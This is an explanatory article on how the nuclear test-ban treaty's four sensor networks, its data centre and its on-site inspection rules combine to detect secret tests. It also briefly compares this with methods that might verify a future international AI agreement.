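# Combining independent detection methods to resist evasion in nuclear test-ban and AI verification

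## What does it mean to verify an agreement by several independent methods?

States that agree to limit their weapons usually want to check on one another, and they seldom rely on a single method. Suppose a state has promised not to test nuclear weapons and then secretly sets one off underground. It might muffle the tremor enough that distant seismometers record nothing remarkable, but radioactive gas may still leak out of the rock and reach an air sampler in another country. A satellite may also photograph the digging of the tunnel months before the test. To stay hidden, the state has to evade all three methods, which is harder than evading any one of them.

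The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) relies on this reasoning. Its worldwide sensor network, the International Monitoring System (IMS), combines seismic, hydroacoustic, infrasound and radionuclide stations. More recently, researchers have asked whether states could verify an agreement on artificial intelligence (AI) in a comparable way, using very different methods. In both fields, whether this approach works depends on which violations each method can reveal and whether the methods would fail separately or together.

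### Gathering evidence and judging it

*Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a handbook from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR) and the London research centre VERTIC, describes verification as collecting and analysing information, then judging from it whether the parties are keeping their agreement. Monitoring is the collecting part. Experts from 25 countries noted in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts to further consider nuclear disarmament verification issues* (2023) that nuclear disarmament verification has no internationally agreed definition. In their working definition, information is gathered and analysed to "enable assessment of compliance".

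Under the CTBT, international staff process the sensor data and pass the results to governments. The staff have no power to declare that a state has broken the treaty, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Article IV*, an article-by-article analysis of the treaty. Governments have to judge for themselves whether the evidence shows a violation, and they can disagree.

Evidence of a secret test has to establish three things: that something happened (detection), what it was (identification) and who caused it (attribution). A recent dispute shows that detection is possible without identification. On 22 June 2020 the IMS recorded two very small seismic events in north-western China, 12 seconds apart. In 2026 the United States alleged that China had carried out a very low-yield nuclear test in June 2020 at Lop Nur, its former test site. The CTBTO (2026), the Vienna organisation that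 runs the IMS, replied in February that its data alone could not establish the cause of the two events with confidence. Attribution would have been easy, since the location points to only one country. An explosion over the open ocean, by contrast, could be clearly nuclear but impossible to attribute with certainty.

A detection threshold is the smallest event that a method can detect with a stated confidence. For nuclear tests it is usually measured by yield, the energy of the explosion expressed as a weight of TNT. The CTBTO puts the current capability of the IMS at about 500 tonnes, roughly a thirtieth of the Hiroshima bomb. That figure is for identifying an event as *consistent with* a nuclear test. The stations can also record events much too small to identify this way, and they recorded the tremors of June 2020, which were far below 500 tonnes.

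A false alarm is the opposite error, in which a method points to a violation that never took place. Mines and quarries can cause false alarms because their large blasts also shake the ground. The CTBTO's *Overview of the verification regime* describes a voluntary measure in which states notify the organisation of chemical explosions of 300 tonnes or more, so that analysts don't at first mistake a mining blast for a bomb. If analysts follow up smaller signals, they will catch smaller tests but also spend more time on earthquakes and quarries. Adding methods doesn't remove this tradeoff. If an alarm from any one method is enough to raise suspicion, each new method adds its own false alarms. Waiting for two methods to agree reduces false alarms but means that analysts miss more real violations.

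In their handbook, UNIDIR and VERTIC hold that complete verifiability is neither achievable nor necessary. They consider a system adequate if it has a reasonable chance of finding a militarily significant violation early enough for the other parties to respond. They attribute much of the benefit to deterrence, because a government that is thinking of cheating can't be sure what the others will find, and additional layers and sources of information make it less sure. This is plausible but hard to test, since nobody can count the violations that governments considered and then dropped. UNIDIR and VERTIC also acknowledge that better detection won't deter a state that doesn't mind getting caught.

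### Coverage and redundancy

A layer is a method, or a group of methods, that can produce evidence of a violation by itself. Adding a layer can help in two ways, which people often confuse.

Coverage means that different methods monitor different places or different kinds of violation. Seismic stations detect shocks in the ground and hydroacoustic stations detect sound in the oceans. With both in place, a state can't escape detection just by moving its test from a desert to the sea. But if the seismic stations miss a test under the desert, the hydroacoustic stations won't detect it either.

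Redundancy means that several methods can detect the same violation. A muffled underground test, for example, shakes the ground and may also release radioactive gas, so both seismometers and air samplers have a chance to detect it. Redundancy can be partial, since air samplers provide that second chance only when gas escapes. Only redundancy supports the claim that a state which evades one method may still be caught by another. Coverage supports a different claim, that no place is left unwatched, and the Federation of American Scientists page stresses coverage when it describes the breadth of the CTBT regime as a deterrent. The number of methods alone therefore shows little about redundancy. Four networks could provide four chances of catching a given test, or one chance in each of four places, and most real systems lie somewhere in between.

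Digging a tunnel breaks no promise, so a photograph of the tunnel in the opening case isn't evidence of a test and doesn't count as a layer in the strict sense. But it can show analysts where to look and make a faint tremor from the same hillside harder to dismiss. UNIDIR and VERTIC use the word "synergy" for this effect, in which separate pieces of information add up to more than each would show alone. This helps less than a second detector would, because it depends on some other method having found something.

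Redundancy helps most when the methods are independent, meaning that the failure of one does not make the failure of another more likely. A common-cause failure undermines this independence because a single event or weakness disables several methods at once. Such a failure is possible under the CTBT because each state owns and operates the IMS stations on its own territory. One government's decision could interrupt data from its seismometers and its air samplers together, even though they rely on different physics. Stations in other countries would keep recording, which would limit the loss of data.

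### What the test-ban treaty bans, and why it is not in force

Article I of the treaty, as published by the CTBTO, forbids each party to set off a nuclear explosion for weapons testing or any other purpose, and obliges it to prevent others from doing so anywhere under its control. The article sets no minimum size, but applying it in practice still requires a threshold. In the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026), its executive director, Daryl Kimball, writes that the five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty all understand the ban to cover any test that produces a self-sustaining fission chain reaction. The monitoring network works well from about 500 tonnes, so a smaller test could break the treaty but might go unidentified.

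The United Nations General Assembly adopted the treaty on 10 September 1996, and it opened for signature in New York two weeks later, on 24 September. After Tonga joined in July 2026, the CTBTO (2026) counted 188 signatories and 179 ratifications. (Its statements from earlier in the year give 187 and 178.)

Thirty years on, the treaty is still not in force. Its drafters made entry into force depend on 44 named states, listed in its Annex 2, which took part in the negotiations and had nuclear power or research reactors at the time. All 44 must ratify, and the treaty takes effect 180 days after the last of them does. Nine have not:

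- China, Egypt, Iran, Israel, Russia and the United States have signed but not ratified.
- India, North Korea and Pakistan have not signed.

The difference between the 188 signatories and the 179 ratifying states is also nine, but it consists of six of the Annex 2 states above and three signatories whose ratification the treaty doesn't need to take effect. The US Senate rejected ratification in 1999 by 51 votes to 48. Russia ratified the treaty but withdrew its ratification in 2023, after President Putin pointed to the US failure to ratify.

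The CTBTO is formally still a preparatory commission, but its sensors already operate provisionally, and 307 of the planned 337 facilities are certified. Two other parts of the verification system cannot be used until the treaty enters into force: on-site inspections, in which an international team searches the ground near a suspicious event, and a formal procedure for asking a state to explain such an event within 48 hours. Kimball argues that without inspections, some very low-yield tests might escape detection and others might show up only as events nobody can classify. The dispute over June 2020 concerns an event that nobody can classify.

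Unresolved events have consequences. Lederer (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*, that the United States and Russia both threatened in late 2025 to resume testing, and that President Trump had accused Russia and China of conducting tests, which both countries deny. The Arms Control Association says nobody has independently confirmed the accusations.

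Governments also do their own monitoring, known as national technical means. For the CTBT, the term covers reconnaissance satellites, ships, aircraft and ground stations, including a state's own seismometers. The treaty lets parties use these means in ways that respect international law, and forbids other parties from interfering with them. According to the Federation of American Scientists page, some states objected during the negotiations that only technically advanced countries had such means and would use them selectively. The United States refused to concede, and the final text allows a request for an inspection to rest on IMS data, national technical means, or both.

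National means add redundancy because they don't share the IMS's stations or data links. But other governments often can't examine the evidence. A state that publishes a satellite image or an intercepted message also reveals what its equipment can do, so it may withhold its best material. National means also don't replace the shared network, even for the richest country. UNIDIR and VERTIC judged that the United States could not match the IMS on its own without spending vastly more.

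### What an agreement on AI would have to check

A modern AI model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, which determine what the model produces in response to a question or an instruction. Developers produce the weights through training, in which a computer starts with more or less random values and adjusts them repeatedly using enormous quantities of text, images and other data. The total number of arithmetic operations this takes is the model's training compute, usually measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). The most capable models take so many operations to train that developers need thousands of specialised chips running together for weeks or months in data centres, large buildings with heavy supplies of power and cooling. But once a model is trained, anyone who holds the weights can copy them like any other file and run the model on far fewer chips than it took to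 train.

States could try to limit several things: the amount of compute in a single training run, the abilities that developers may build into a model, the ways companies or armed forces use it, or who may hold the weights. Four kinds of check come up most often:

- **Compute accounting** adds up how much computing a developer did.
- **Hardware attestation** relies on a chip's cryptographically signed statement of its identity and the software it runs.
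- **Behavioural testing** judges a model by its outputs on chosen tasks.
- **Interpretability** judges it by examining its internal computations.

The difference between coverage and redundancy also applies to AI agreements. If an agreement capped the size of training runs, compute accounting and hardware attestation would provide redundancy, because both might expose a run over the cap. If an agreement banned a particular dangerous ability, a developer might produce it with a run well under any cap. Compute records would then show nothing wrong, and only checks on the finished model could reveal the breach.

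AI is also the harder case because the CTBT is a complete ban, while an AI agreement would probably be a limit. UNIDIR and VERTIC observe that a complete ban is almost always easier to verify than a limit, because any instance is a violation. This was one reason the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1987 to have no intermediate-range missiles rather than a small number. Under a limit on AI, a forbidden training run would use the same kinds of chips and buildings as the many permitted ones.

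Such agreements were still hypothetical in July 2025, when Harack, Trager and colleagues examined several possible ones in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025). They concluded that, even on deliberately pessimistic assumptions, states could verify rules on AI development and deployment in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. One route would be to install purpose-built verification hardware in the data centres. They were much less hopeful about detailed rules for mobile devices that use AI, such as weapons, where they expected severe political obstacles. On that timetable, no interstate AI agreement is likely to have a working technical verification system as of December 2026, though states could sign one well before the equipment to check it exists.

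## What do the test-ban treaty's four sensor networks detect?

An underground nuclear explosion shakes the rock around it. It can also send sound into the air or a nearby ocean, and it creates radioactive atoms, some of which may leak to the surface. The IMS has a separate network for each of these signals. The seismic, hydroacoustic and infrasound networks record waves in the ground, the sea and the air, which show when and where something released energy. The radionuclide network collects radioactive material from the air. It is slower, but according to the CTBTO's *Monitoring Technologies*, it is the only one of the four that can confirm that an explosion was nuclear.

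### How negotiators settled on these four

In the summer of 1958, experts from eight countries on both sides of the Cold War met in Geneva to work out how to police a test ban. The CIA's *Policing Nuclear Test Ban* lists the signals they agreed to look for: sound waves, radioactive debris, seismic waves and the radio pulse that an explosion gives off. They made no recommendations for explosions higher than about 30 to 50 kilometres, because they had too little experience of them. They also knew that one method would often need help from another. For example, the CIA account says they wanted other methods used alongside recordings of sound waves, because meteors, volcanoes and undersea disturbances can resemble an explosion in those recordings.

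Underground tests gave them the most trouble because only one had taken place before they met, leaving them almost nothing to compare with earthquakes. *What are the Prospects for a Nuclear Test Ban?*, an article from the time in Air & Space Forces Magazine, quotes their estimate that 20 to 100 earthquakes a year on the continents would look the same on a seismometer as a deep five-kiloton test. They proposed about 180 control teams around the world to inspect the sites of such events. According to Richards and Zavales's history of test-ban monitoring, people still generally thought seismic methods inadequate in 1963. Partly for that reason, the treaty that the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain concluded that year banned tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, but not underground.

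Governments later set up a Group of Scientific Experts to study how countries could work together to detect and identify seismic events. The mandate for the test-ban negotiations, reprinted by the Conference on Disarmament (1996), names this group and calls for a working group on verification. The talks opened in January 1994. According to the Acronym Institute's *ACRONYM Report No.9* (1996), the first year went mostly to groundwork because China wanted to continue testing and France wanted to keep the option open until its presidential election in May 1995. A trial seismic network about as large as the one the treaty would require ran under the Conference from January 1995.

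By then the list of methods was short. Lawrence, Haralabus and colleagues write in *The CTBT Hydroacoustic Network at 25 years* that a preliminary session in 1993 had chosen seismic, hydroacoustic, infrasound and radionuclide monitoring for closer study. The United States was still considering other options. The Department of Energy's *Arms Control and Nonproliferation Technologies* (1994) includes ground-based detectors for an explosion's flash and for its electromagnetic pulse, the radio signal on the 1958 list. Neither type of detector became part of the IMS, nor did satellites.

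The monitoring system includes an infrasound network because the CTBTO had no satellite access of its own, according to the National Academy of Sciences' *Technical Issues Related to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2002). Satellites are very good at detecting explosions in the atmosphere, but they belong to a few states. Cost also shaped the hydroacoustic network. Lawrence and colleagues describe a first proposal for 20 stations with underwater microphones cabled to shore, which negotiators found too expensive. They agreed on 11, then asked for a cheaper version, and ended up with six cabled stations and five seismometers on islands.

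### Seismic stations and the problem of earthquakes

An underground explosion pushes rock outwards in every direction. The push travels as a P-wave (P for primary), in which the rock moves back and forth along the wave's path. In an earthquake, blocks of rock slide past each other, which produces strong S-waves (S for secondary), in which the rock moves from side to side. S-waves travel at about 60 per cent of the speed of P-waves and so arrive later. Both are body waves, which pass through the Earth's interior. Surface waves travel along the Earth's surface, and shallow earthquakes produce stronger ones than explosions do.

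Body waves lose little strength between about 2,500 and 9,000 kilometres from their source, so stations abroad can monitor even a large country. Stations within about 1,600 kilometres receive waves that have passed through the crust and upper mantle, where varied geology distorts them, but these stations record more detail and pick up much smaller explosions. After the Soviet Union broke up, seismologists gained access to old recordings from Central Asia. The National Academy of Sciences reports that they used these recordings to find 26 explosions at the Semipalatinsk test site in Kazakhstan that the distant stations had not revealed, most of them below one kiloton.

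A modern station records ground motion in three directions. Many IMS sites have an array, typically 5 to 30 sensors spread over several square kilometres. The order in which a wave reaches the sensors shows the direction it came from, and combining their recordings reveals signals that noise would hide at a single sensor.

The treaty provides for 170 seismic stations. Fifty primary stations send data to Vienna continuously. Another 120 auxiliary stations also record continuously but send data only when the data centre requests a particular period, so analysts use them to study events that the primary stations have already found. In 2002 the National Academy of Sciences calculated that using the auxiliary stations continuously would lower the detection threshold across Europe, Asia and North Africa by about a quarter of a magnitude unit, enough to detect explosions little more than half as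 large. The National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012), a study by the same US academies, calls this technically straightforward but politically difficult. The treaty makes auxiliary data available only on request, and the host states pay for the stations.

Nearly everything the stations record has nothing to do with nuclear testing. The National Research Council counts about 21 seismic events a day above magnitude 4 and roughly ten times as many above magnitude 3. Most are earthquakes, but mining companies also use several million tons of explosives a year, and mines sometimes collapse.

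Analysts can rule out many of these events by their location. Nobody can place a bomb 50 kilometres down, so they can dismiss any event they are confident was that deep. For the rest, they compare two measures of size. Body-wave magnitude (mb) comes from the height of the P-wave on the recording, and surface-wave magnitude (Ms) from the height of the surface waves. If a shallow earthquake and an explosion have the same mb, the earthquake's surface waves are typically six to eight times larger. Magnitude scales are logarithmic, so the difference in Ms is 0.8 to 0.9.

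The comparison works well for larger events, but surface waves from events much below magnitude 4 are usually too weak to measure at a distance. Using a screening rule based on this comparison, the CTBTO nearly dismissed North Korea's 2006 and 2009 explosions as earthquake-like. It adopted a new rule in 2010.

For smaller events, analysts compare the strength of high-frequency P-waves and S-waves at nearby stations. The National Research Council gives examples in which this comparison identified explosions of only a few tons. The method requires good recordings of earlier earthquakes and explosions in the same region, and it works less well where S-waves fade quickly, such as in parts of the Middle East.

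Mine blasts are a different problem because they are explosions. Miners usually split a large blast into many small charges fired a fraction of a second apart, and high-frequency recordings show this sequence. But a single chemical charge buried deep enough to contain its effects produces the same seismic signal as a small nuclear explosion, so even excellent seismic data can't prove that an explosion was nuclear.

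### Turning magnitude into yield

Seismologists measure events by magnitude, while governments usually talk about yield. The National Research Council's conversion formulas apply to well-coupled tests, in which the explosive is in close contact with the surrounding rock:

- **Lop Nor, eastern Kazakhstan and northern India:** mb = 4.45 + 0.75 log Y
- **Nevada:** mb = 4.05 + 0.75 log Y

Y is the yield in kilotons, and the logarithm is to base 10. The first number in each formula is the magnitude of a one-kiloton test, since the logarithm of 1 is zero. It is higher for Lop Nor because P-waves from there travel more efficiently.

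Suppose a station network measures an event at magnitude 4.45. At Lop Nor, that magnitude corresponds to a yield of one kiloton. In Nevada, 0.75 log Y must equal the remaining 0.40, so log Y is about 0.53 and Y is about 3.4 kilotons. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union argued for years over how magnitude related to yield at their test sites, and they settled the matter only after close technical cooperation.

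The 0.75 in the formulas means that a test ten times as large has a magnitude only 0.75 higher. The multiplier is 1.0 for explosions of different sizes at the same depth, but testers generally buried bigger devices deeper to contain them, and deeper explosions turned a smaller share of their energy into seismic waves.

The National Research Council uses a multiplier of 1.0 for all events below magnitude 4, because it considers very small tests unlikely at the depths that 0.75 would imply. At magnitude 3.8 in a region like Lop Nor, a multiplier of 0.75 gives a yield of about 140 tons, and 1.0 gives about 220. Using 1.0 avoids overstating the network's sensitivity. These figures don't apply to every kind of ground, because the yield for a given magnitude can be ten or more times larger or smaller than in hard rock, depending on the material around the device.

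### Hydroacoustic stations

Sound can cross an entire ocean because its speed changes with depth. It travels more slowly in a middle layer than in the warm water above or the high-pressure water below. Sound waves bend towards this slower layer, so much of the sound stays trapped in it and loses little energy. According to the National Academy of Sciences, instruments thousands of kilometres away can readily detect an explosion of a few kilograms in most of the deep ocean.

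At each of the six cabled stations, underwater microphones called hydrophones float in groups of three near the middle of this layer. They are spaced apart so that analysts can work out a sound's direction, and each takes 250 readings a second. The other five stations are on islands. When sound from the ocean hits an island's underwater slope, it continues through the ground as a seismic wave called a T-phase, which a seismometer records. Lawrence and colleagues describe these cheaper stations as much noisier, and analysts can't use the arrival times they record to locate an event.

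Eleven hydroacoustic stations are enough to monitor the oceans because sound travels so far in water and the seismic network helps. The hydroacoustic network is most sensitive in the southern oceans, where there are few seismic stations, while the seismic network is strong in the northern oceans. The two networks mostly extend each other's coverage, in the sense used in the previous section. The National Research Council put the detection threshold for explosions in water at ten tons or less worldwide, and under one ton in most of the oceans.

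The hydrophones also record earthquakes, undersea volcanoes, cracking ice, whales and survey ships' airguns. An underwater explosion differs from most of these in two ways. Its gas bubble expands and contracts repeatedly, which leaves a regular pattern in the recording called a bubble pulse. The explosion also produces strong signals up to about 100 hertz (cycles per second), whereas most earthquake sounds contain little above 30 hertz. Some ice and volcanic events also produce strong signals above 30 hertz, and analysts use their locations to rule them out.

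Hydroacoustic recordings alone can't distinguish a nuclear explosion from a large chemical one. But large chemical explosions are rare at sea, so any possible nuclear explosion there would get close attention.

These stations can also help when they record nothing. About 70 per cent of earthquakes happen under the ocean. If a seismic event was definitely under the ocean and no strong sound accompanied it, analysts can usually conclude that it was an earthquake, since a nuclear explosion in the water would have been extremely loud.

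### Infrasound stations

Infrasound is sound too low for people to hear, between about 0.01 and 10 hertz. Large explosions in the atmosphere produce it, and it can travel for thousands of kilometres because the air absorbs little of it. Ground motion from an underground explosion can also shake the air above and produce a weaker signal.

The 60 planned stations measure tiny changes in air pressure at several points. Wind causes similar changes, but they vary from spot to spot, so averaging the pressure over an area reduces them. The newest station, at Palmer Station in Antarctica, has four sites. The University of Alaska Fairbanks' *UAF installs final U.S. piece in nuclear treaty monitoring system* describes clusters of 24 noise-reduction lines spreading out like spokes at each site.

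Of the three networks that record waves, the infrasound network probably detects the most varied false candidates for a nuclear explosion. The CTBTO lists volcanoes, earthquakes, meteors, storms, auroras, mining, aircraft and rocket launches. The Seismological Society of America's *Seismologists Are at the Heart of the Next 30 Years* adds water released from a North Korean dam, which researchers detected with infrasound stations in South Korea about five hours before the high water arrived. In its early years, the network produced so many false alarms that the data centre sometimes had to turn off its automatic infrasound processing.

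Wind and temperature bend infrasound and change its speed, so it gives less precise locations than seismic waves. In 2002, the National Academy of Sciences projected that the finished infrasound network would detect explosions below one kiloton everywhere. In 2012, the National Research Council estimated that the 42 stations then running could detect a one-kiloton explosion over 80 per cent of the Earth's surface, and expected the complete network to cover 90 to 95 per cent.

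### Radionuclide stations

When uranium or plutonium atoms split, they leave radioactive fragments. After an explosion in the atmosphere, many of these attach to dust and drift with the wind. Each of the 80 planned radionuclide stations pumps large volumes of air through a filter and measures the gamma rays from the trapped particles. Different radioactive substances emit gamma rays of different energies, so the measurement shows which ones are present. Sixteen laboratories can reexamine samples in more detail.

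Particles from an underground test mostly stay underground. Xenon is harder to contain because it is a noble gas and hardly reacts with anything, so it can escape through cracks, at once or over weeks and months. When the treaty enters into force, it therefore requires 40 of the 80 stations to monitor xenon as well as particles. Xenon monitoring was still a new idea when negotiators wrote the treaty, and the CTBTO did not decide until 1999 to set up an international experiment to test the equipment.

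Four radioactive forms (isotopes) of xenon help distinguish an explosion from a power reactor: xenon-131m, xenon-133, xenon-133m and xenon-135. Half of any xenon-135 decays in about nine hours, compared with about five days for xenon-133 and about twelve days for xenon-131m. An explosion creates its fission products almost instantly. A power reactor runs for months, so the longer-lived isotopes build up while the short-lived ones decay nearly as fast as they form. Fresh xenon from an explosion therefore contains a larger share of short-lived isotopes than xenon from a reactor.

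Analysts can also work backwards from a measured ratio of xenon isotopes to estimate when an explosion took place, provided that enough of at least two isotopes survives to measure. Ten days after an explosion, a quarter of the original xenon-133 is left and a little over half of the xenon-131m, so the ratio of xenon-133 to xenon-131m has dropped to about 45 per cent of its starting value. Real calculations are harder, because other fission products keep decaying into xenon.

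Civilian nuclear industry is the main source of confusion, because reactors and plants that make medical isotopes also release xenon. The isotope plants irradiate uranium only briefly, so their xenon can look more like a bomb's than reactor xenon does. The CTBTO's analysts rank each radionuclide measurement from 1 to 5, with 5 the most consistent with a nuclear test. In 2012 the National Research Council reported that a few measurements a year reached level 5 for other reasons, including medical isotope production. The CTBTO ran three transportable xenon detectors in Japan in 2025 to learn what xenon levels are normal, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026).

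Xenon reaches a station only after days in the wind, so a detection doesn't directly show where the gas came from. Analysts use atmospheric transport modelling, which simulates how air moved based on weather data. They can run the model backwards from the station to find a region where the gas could have started, but this is too imprecise to pinpoint a test site, so they need the seismic location for that. If seismometers have already found a suspicious event, analysts can run the model forwards from that place and time to see which stations the gas should have reached and when.

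A CTBTO calculation published by the National Research Council gave an average 97 per cent chance of detecting a one-kiloton atmospheric explosion within 14 days. For an underground explosion of the same size, the figure was 88 per cent with 39 xenon stations. The underground figure assumed that a tenth of the radioactive xenon escaped promptly, so it applies only to tests that leak gas in this way. The National Research Council judged that xenon might be detectable away from the site in at least half of underground tests of around one kiloton or more. In the rest, the network might have nothing to detect, however many stations it had.

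### Four networks do not mean four chances

In 2002 the National Academy of Sciences rated how much each detection method contributes in each place where a state might test. It rated the four IMS technologies and two that the IMS doesn't use: electromagnetic sensors, which detect an explosion's flash, radio pulse or radiation, and satellite imagery, which companies were already selling.

| Where the test happens | Seismic | Radionuclide | Hydroacoustic | Infrasound | Electromagnetic | Satellite imagery |
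|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Underground | major | major | secondary | secondary | secondary | major |
| Under water | major | major | major | secondary | secondary | major |
| Atmosphere | secondary | major | secondary | major | major | secondary |
| Near space | none | none | none | none | major | secondary |

Only two of the four IMS networks, seismic and radionuclide, make a major contribution to detecting underground tests. Underground is the most important environment to monitor because every known test since 1980 has taken place there, and the National Academy of Sciences considers it the best place both to hide a test and to learn from one. Three networks make a major contribution in the ocean. None does in near space, so detection there depends entirely on countries with suitable satellites.

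An underground test may offer fewer than two chances of detection, because the radionuclide network can detect it only if radioactive material leaks out. Seismometers give the time and place of an explosion, and xenon shows that it was nuclear. If analysts detect xenon without a seismic event, they may suspect a test but have only a vague idea of where to look, while a seismic event without xenon may give them a precise location but no proof that it was nuclear.

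The ratings are expert judgements from 2002, when only 29 of the 80 radionuclide stations were operating, and "major" has no numerical definition. A secondary method can still change a conclusion. For example, a blast in an open mine often produces infrasound, while a small underground nuclear test is not expected to unless it breaks through to the surface, which would also release a great deal of radioactive material. Later work has made more use of infrasound and seismic data together, which helps analysts tell explosions apart but doesn't make infrasound a reliable detector of deeply buried tests.

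### How the data centre combines the signals

The stations send their data to the CTBTO's International Data Centre in Vienna for processing. Software first picks out possible signals at each station, then groups those that appear to come from the same event, a step called association. Association is hard because there are tens of thousands of signals a day, and many overlap. At the prototype data centre in the 1990s, 40 per cent or more of a day's signals matched no event, mostly because they came from events too small for three stations to detect.

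A useful location usually requires at least three stations. The software finds a place, depth and starting time that would explain when the waves arrived at each station, and it gives an area of uncertainty around the result. The CTBTO aims to keep this area within 1,000 square kilometres because that is the largest area the treaty allows for an on-site inspection.

Automatic lists of events come out one, four and six hours after an event. Analysts then correct them and publish the Reviewed Event Bulletin, which merges seismic, hydroacoustic and infrasound data. In 2012 this took about ten days, and the National Research Council expected the limit to be about two days once the treaty is in force. At that time, hydroacoustic data contributed to roughly 20 to 30 per cent of the centre's analyses of seismic events.

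In 2025 the CTBTO's member states approved a new program called NET-VISA as the starting point for the analysts' work. It uses Bayesian statistics to find the set of events that best explains the recordings from all three networks, given what earlier records show.

Separate analysts review the radionuclide data and report them in their own bulletin. Atmospheric modelling then shows whether a detection fits the time and place of an event in the bulletin from the three wave-recording networks. The CTBTO therefore merges those three networks closely but links them more loosely to the radionuclide network. For an underground test, this looser link connects the explosion to evidence that it was nuclear.

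All four networks share a communications system and a data centre, so a fault in either could disrupt all four at once. The CTBTO has duplicated the centre's computer network, and states can keep their own copies of the data. In 2025 the communications system was available 96.6 per cent of the time, against a target of 99.5 per cent. The CTBTO attributes the shortfall largely to long power cuts and maintenance at particular stations. Availability was 99.6 per cent when those stations were excluded, so most of the lost time was local.

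### Why states make the judgement

The data centre detects and locates events, but the treaty gives it only a supporting role in identifying them. It can screen out events that look like earthquakes and give expert technical advice to governments that ask for it. An event stays on the list after screening because it lacks the features that would have let the centre screen it out, so its presence there isn't an accusation.

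That leaves identification and attribution to each state. One practical argument for this arrangement is that governments can use evidence the CTBTO doesn't have. Thousands of seismometers outside the IMS record earthquakes for other purposes, and some may be much closer to a suspicious event. States can also draw on their national technical means. For a test at sea, they might need to know which ships were nearby, and IMS sensors don't record that. The National Research Council notes that the United States doesn't rely on the CTBTO's screening to decide whether an event was a nuclear explosion.

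This works less well for states without specialists of their own. Since 2022 the CTBTO has run a programme to enable every signatory to use the data, and 17 states have set up or revived a national data centre in that time. A government without a centre still formally has access to the same data, but in a dispute it may have to trust another government's interpretation.

### The network in 2026

The CTBTO's annual report gives these station counts for the end of 2025:

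| Network | Planned | Certified |
|---|---|---|
| Primary seismic | 50 | 45 |
| Auxiliary seismic | 120 | 110 |
| Hydroacoustic | 11 | 11 |
| Infrasound | 60 | 54 |
| Radionuclide | 80 | 73 |
| Laboratories | 16 | 14 |

That makes 293 stations and 14 laboratories, or 307 facilities, the total that the CTBTO was still quoting in 2026. The Palmer infrasound station was certified on 5 October 2026, which would bring the total to 308 if nothing else has changed. Xenon monitoring, one of the two parts of the IMS that matter most for underground tests, is the least complete. Of its 40 planned systems, 32 were in place and 26 were certified, and only five laboratories were certified to analyse noble gases.

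Certified stations don't always work. Half of the hydroacoustic station at Diego Garcia in the Indian Ocean stopped sending data in 2014 because of a cable fault, but the network still counted as complete from 2017. The CTBTO repaired the cable in 2026, and its *HA08 North repaired* announced full hydroacoustic coverage for the first time. In 2025, the CTBTO made 18 urgent purchases for stations that had failed or were at risk of failing.

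The organisation publicly puts the whole system's capability at about 500 tonnes, but its wording has varied. On 6 February, Floyd (2026), in *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO*, spoke of *detecting* explosions of that size. Eleven days later he spoke of *identifying* events consistent with them, which is a stricter test. In April he said the CTBTO was "way less confident" below 500 tonnes, the news outlet Rudaw reported.

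The National Research Council's older estimates are lower than Floyd's 500 tonnes for much of the world. The Council estimated that the IMS, with 38 primary stations sending data in 2007, had a 90 per cent chance of detecting a magnitude 3.8 event anywhere on Earth. That magnitude corresponds to about 220 tons where rock carries P-waves well and 560 tons where it carries them poorly. For Asia, Europe and North Africa the threshold was magnitude 3.4, or about 90 to 220 tons. Part of the difference may be that these figures are for detecting and locating a well-coupled explosion, not for showing that it was nuclear. Floyd's two February statements give no confidence level or rock type for the 500 tonnes, so the figures can't be compared exactly. As a threshold for detection alone, 500 tonnes looks cautious for most of Eurasia and about right for places where seismic waves travel poorly.

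## What can an on-site inspection add to the sensors?

Governments may be able to locate an event from the sensor data but not explain it, such as an underground explosion with no trace of xenon. An on-site inspection would let a team look there for evidence that distant sensors can't collect, such as radioactive gas in the soil or a collapsed cavity underground. No real CTBT inspection can take place before the treaty enters into force, so practical experience so far comes from exercises, including three large ones.

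### Asking for an inspection

The treaty and its Protocol (CTBTO, 2023) encourage states to discuss suspicions before requesting an inspection. A state can question the other state directly or go through the Executive Council, a body of 51 member states chosen by region. An exchange through the Council takes at most four days, with 24 hours for the Council to pass the question on, 48 hours for the other state to answer, and 24 hours for the Council to forward the reply. A state may also skip the talks and request an inspection straight away if it explains why.

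A party may request an inspection on any party's territory or in an area that no state controls, such as the high seas. The request must rest on technical evidence from the IMS or a state's own monitoring, so a defector's story alone would apparently not be enough. The requesting state must give the event's estimated time, place and depth, with margins of error, and hand over all the data behind the request, including any from spy satellites.

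The state must also draw the proposed search area on a map. The area must be continuous, cover no more than 1,000 square kilometres and measure no more than 50 kilometres across in any direction. A square of the maximum size would be about 32 kilometres on each side.

The Council must decide within 96 hours of receiving the request, and the accused state has up to 72 of those hours to explain. Approval takes at least 30 votes out of 51, so an abstention has the same effect as a vote against. The requesting and accused states can join the debate but can't vote. If the Council finds a request frivolous or abusive, it can make the requesting state pay for the preparations and suspend its right to request inspections.

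Some people doubt, from experience with other treaties, that a request for an inspection would ever get 30 votes in the Executive Council. The National Research Council mentions this doubt but agrees with the National Academy of Sciences' 2002 study that the possibility of an inspection deters cheating even if none takes place, and that inspections let an innocent state clear its name. The deterrence argument is less convincing for a government that expects its friends on the Executive Council to block the vote.

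### From arrival to judgement

A state can't refuse an inspection that the Council has approved. The team must reach the country within six days of the request, so preparations begin before the Council votes. It must start work within 72 hours of arriving. The team can have no more than 40 people in the country at a time, except during drilling, and none may come from the requesting or the inspected state.

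For the first 25 days after approval, inspectors may look around, take photographs, measure radiation, collect samples and monitor aftershocks. By the end of that period they must send the Council a progress report. Unless a majority of the Council votes within 72 hours to stop the inspection, it continues and the team may begin surveying for buried structures. Drilling for radioactive samples needs a separate majority vote. An inspection can last 60 days from its approval, and the Council can extend it by up to 70 more.

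Under these rules, 22 Council members can prevent an inspection by withholding their votes, but it takes 26 to end one after the progress report.

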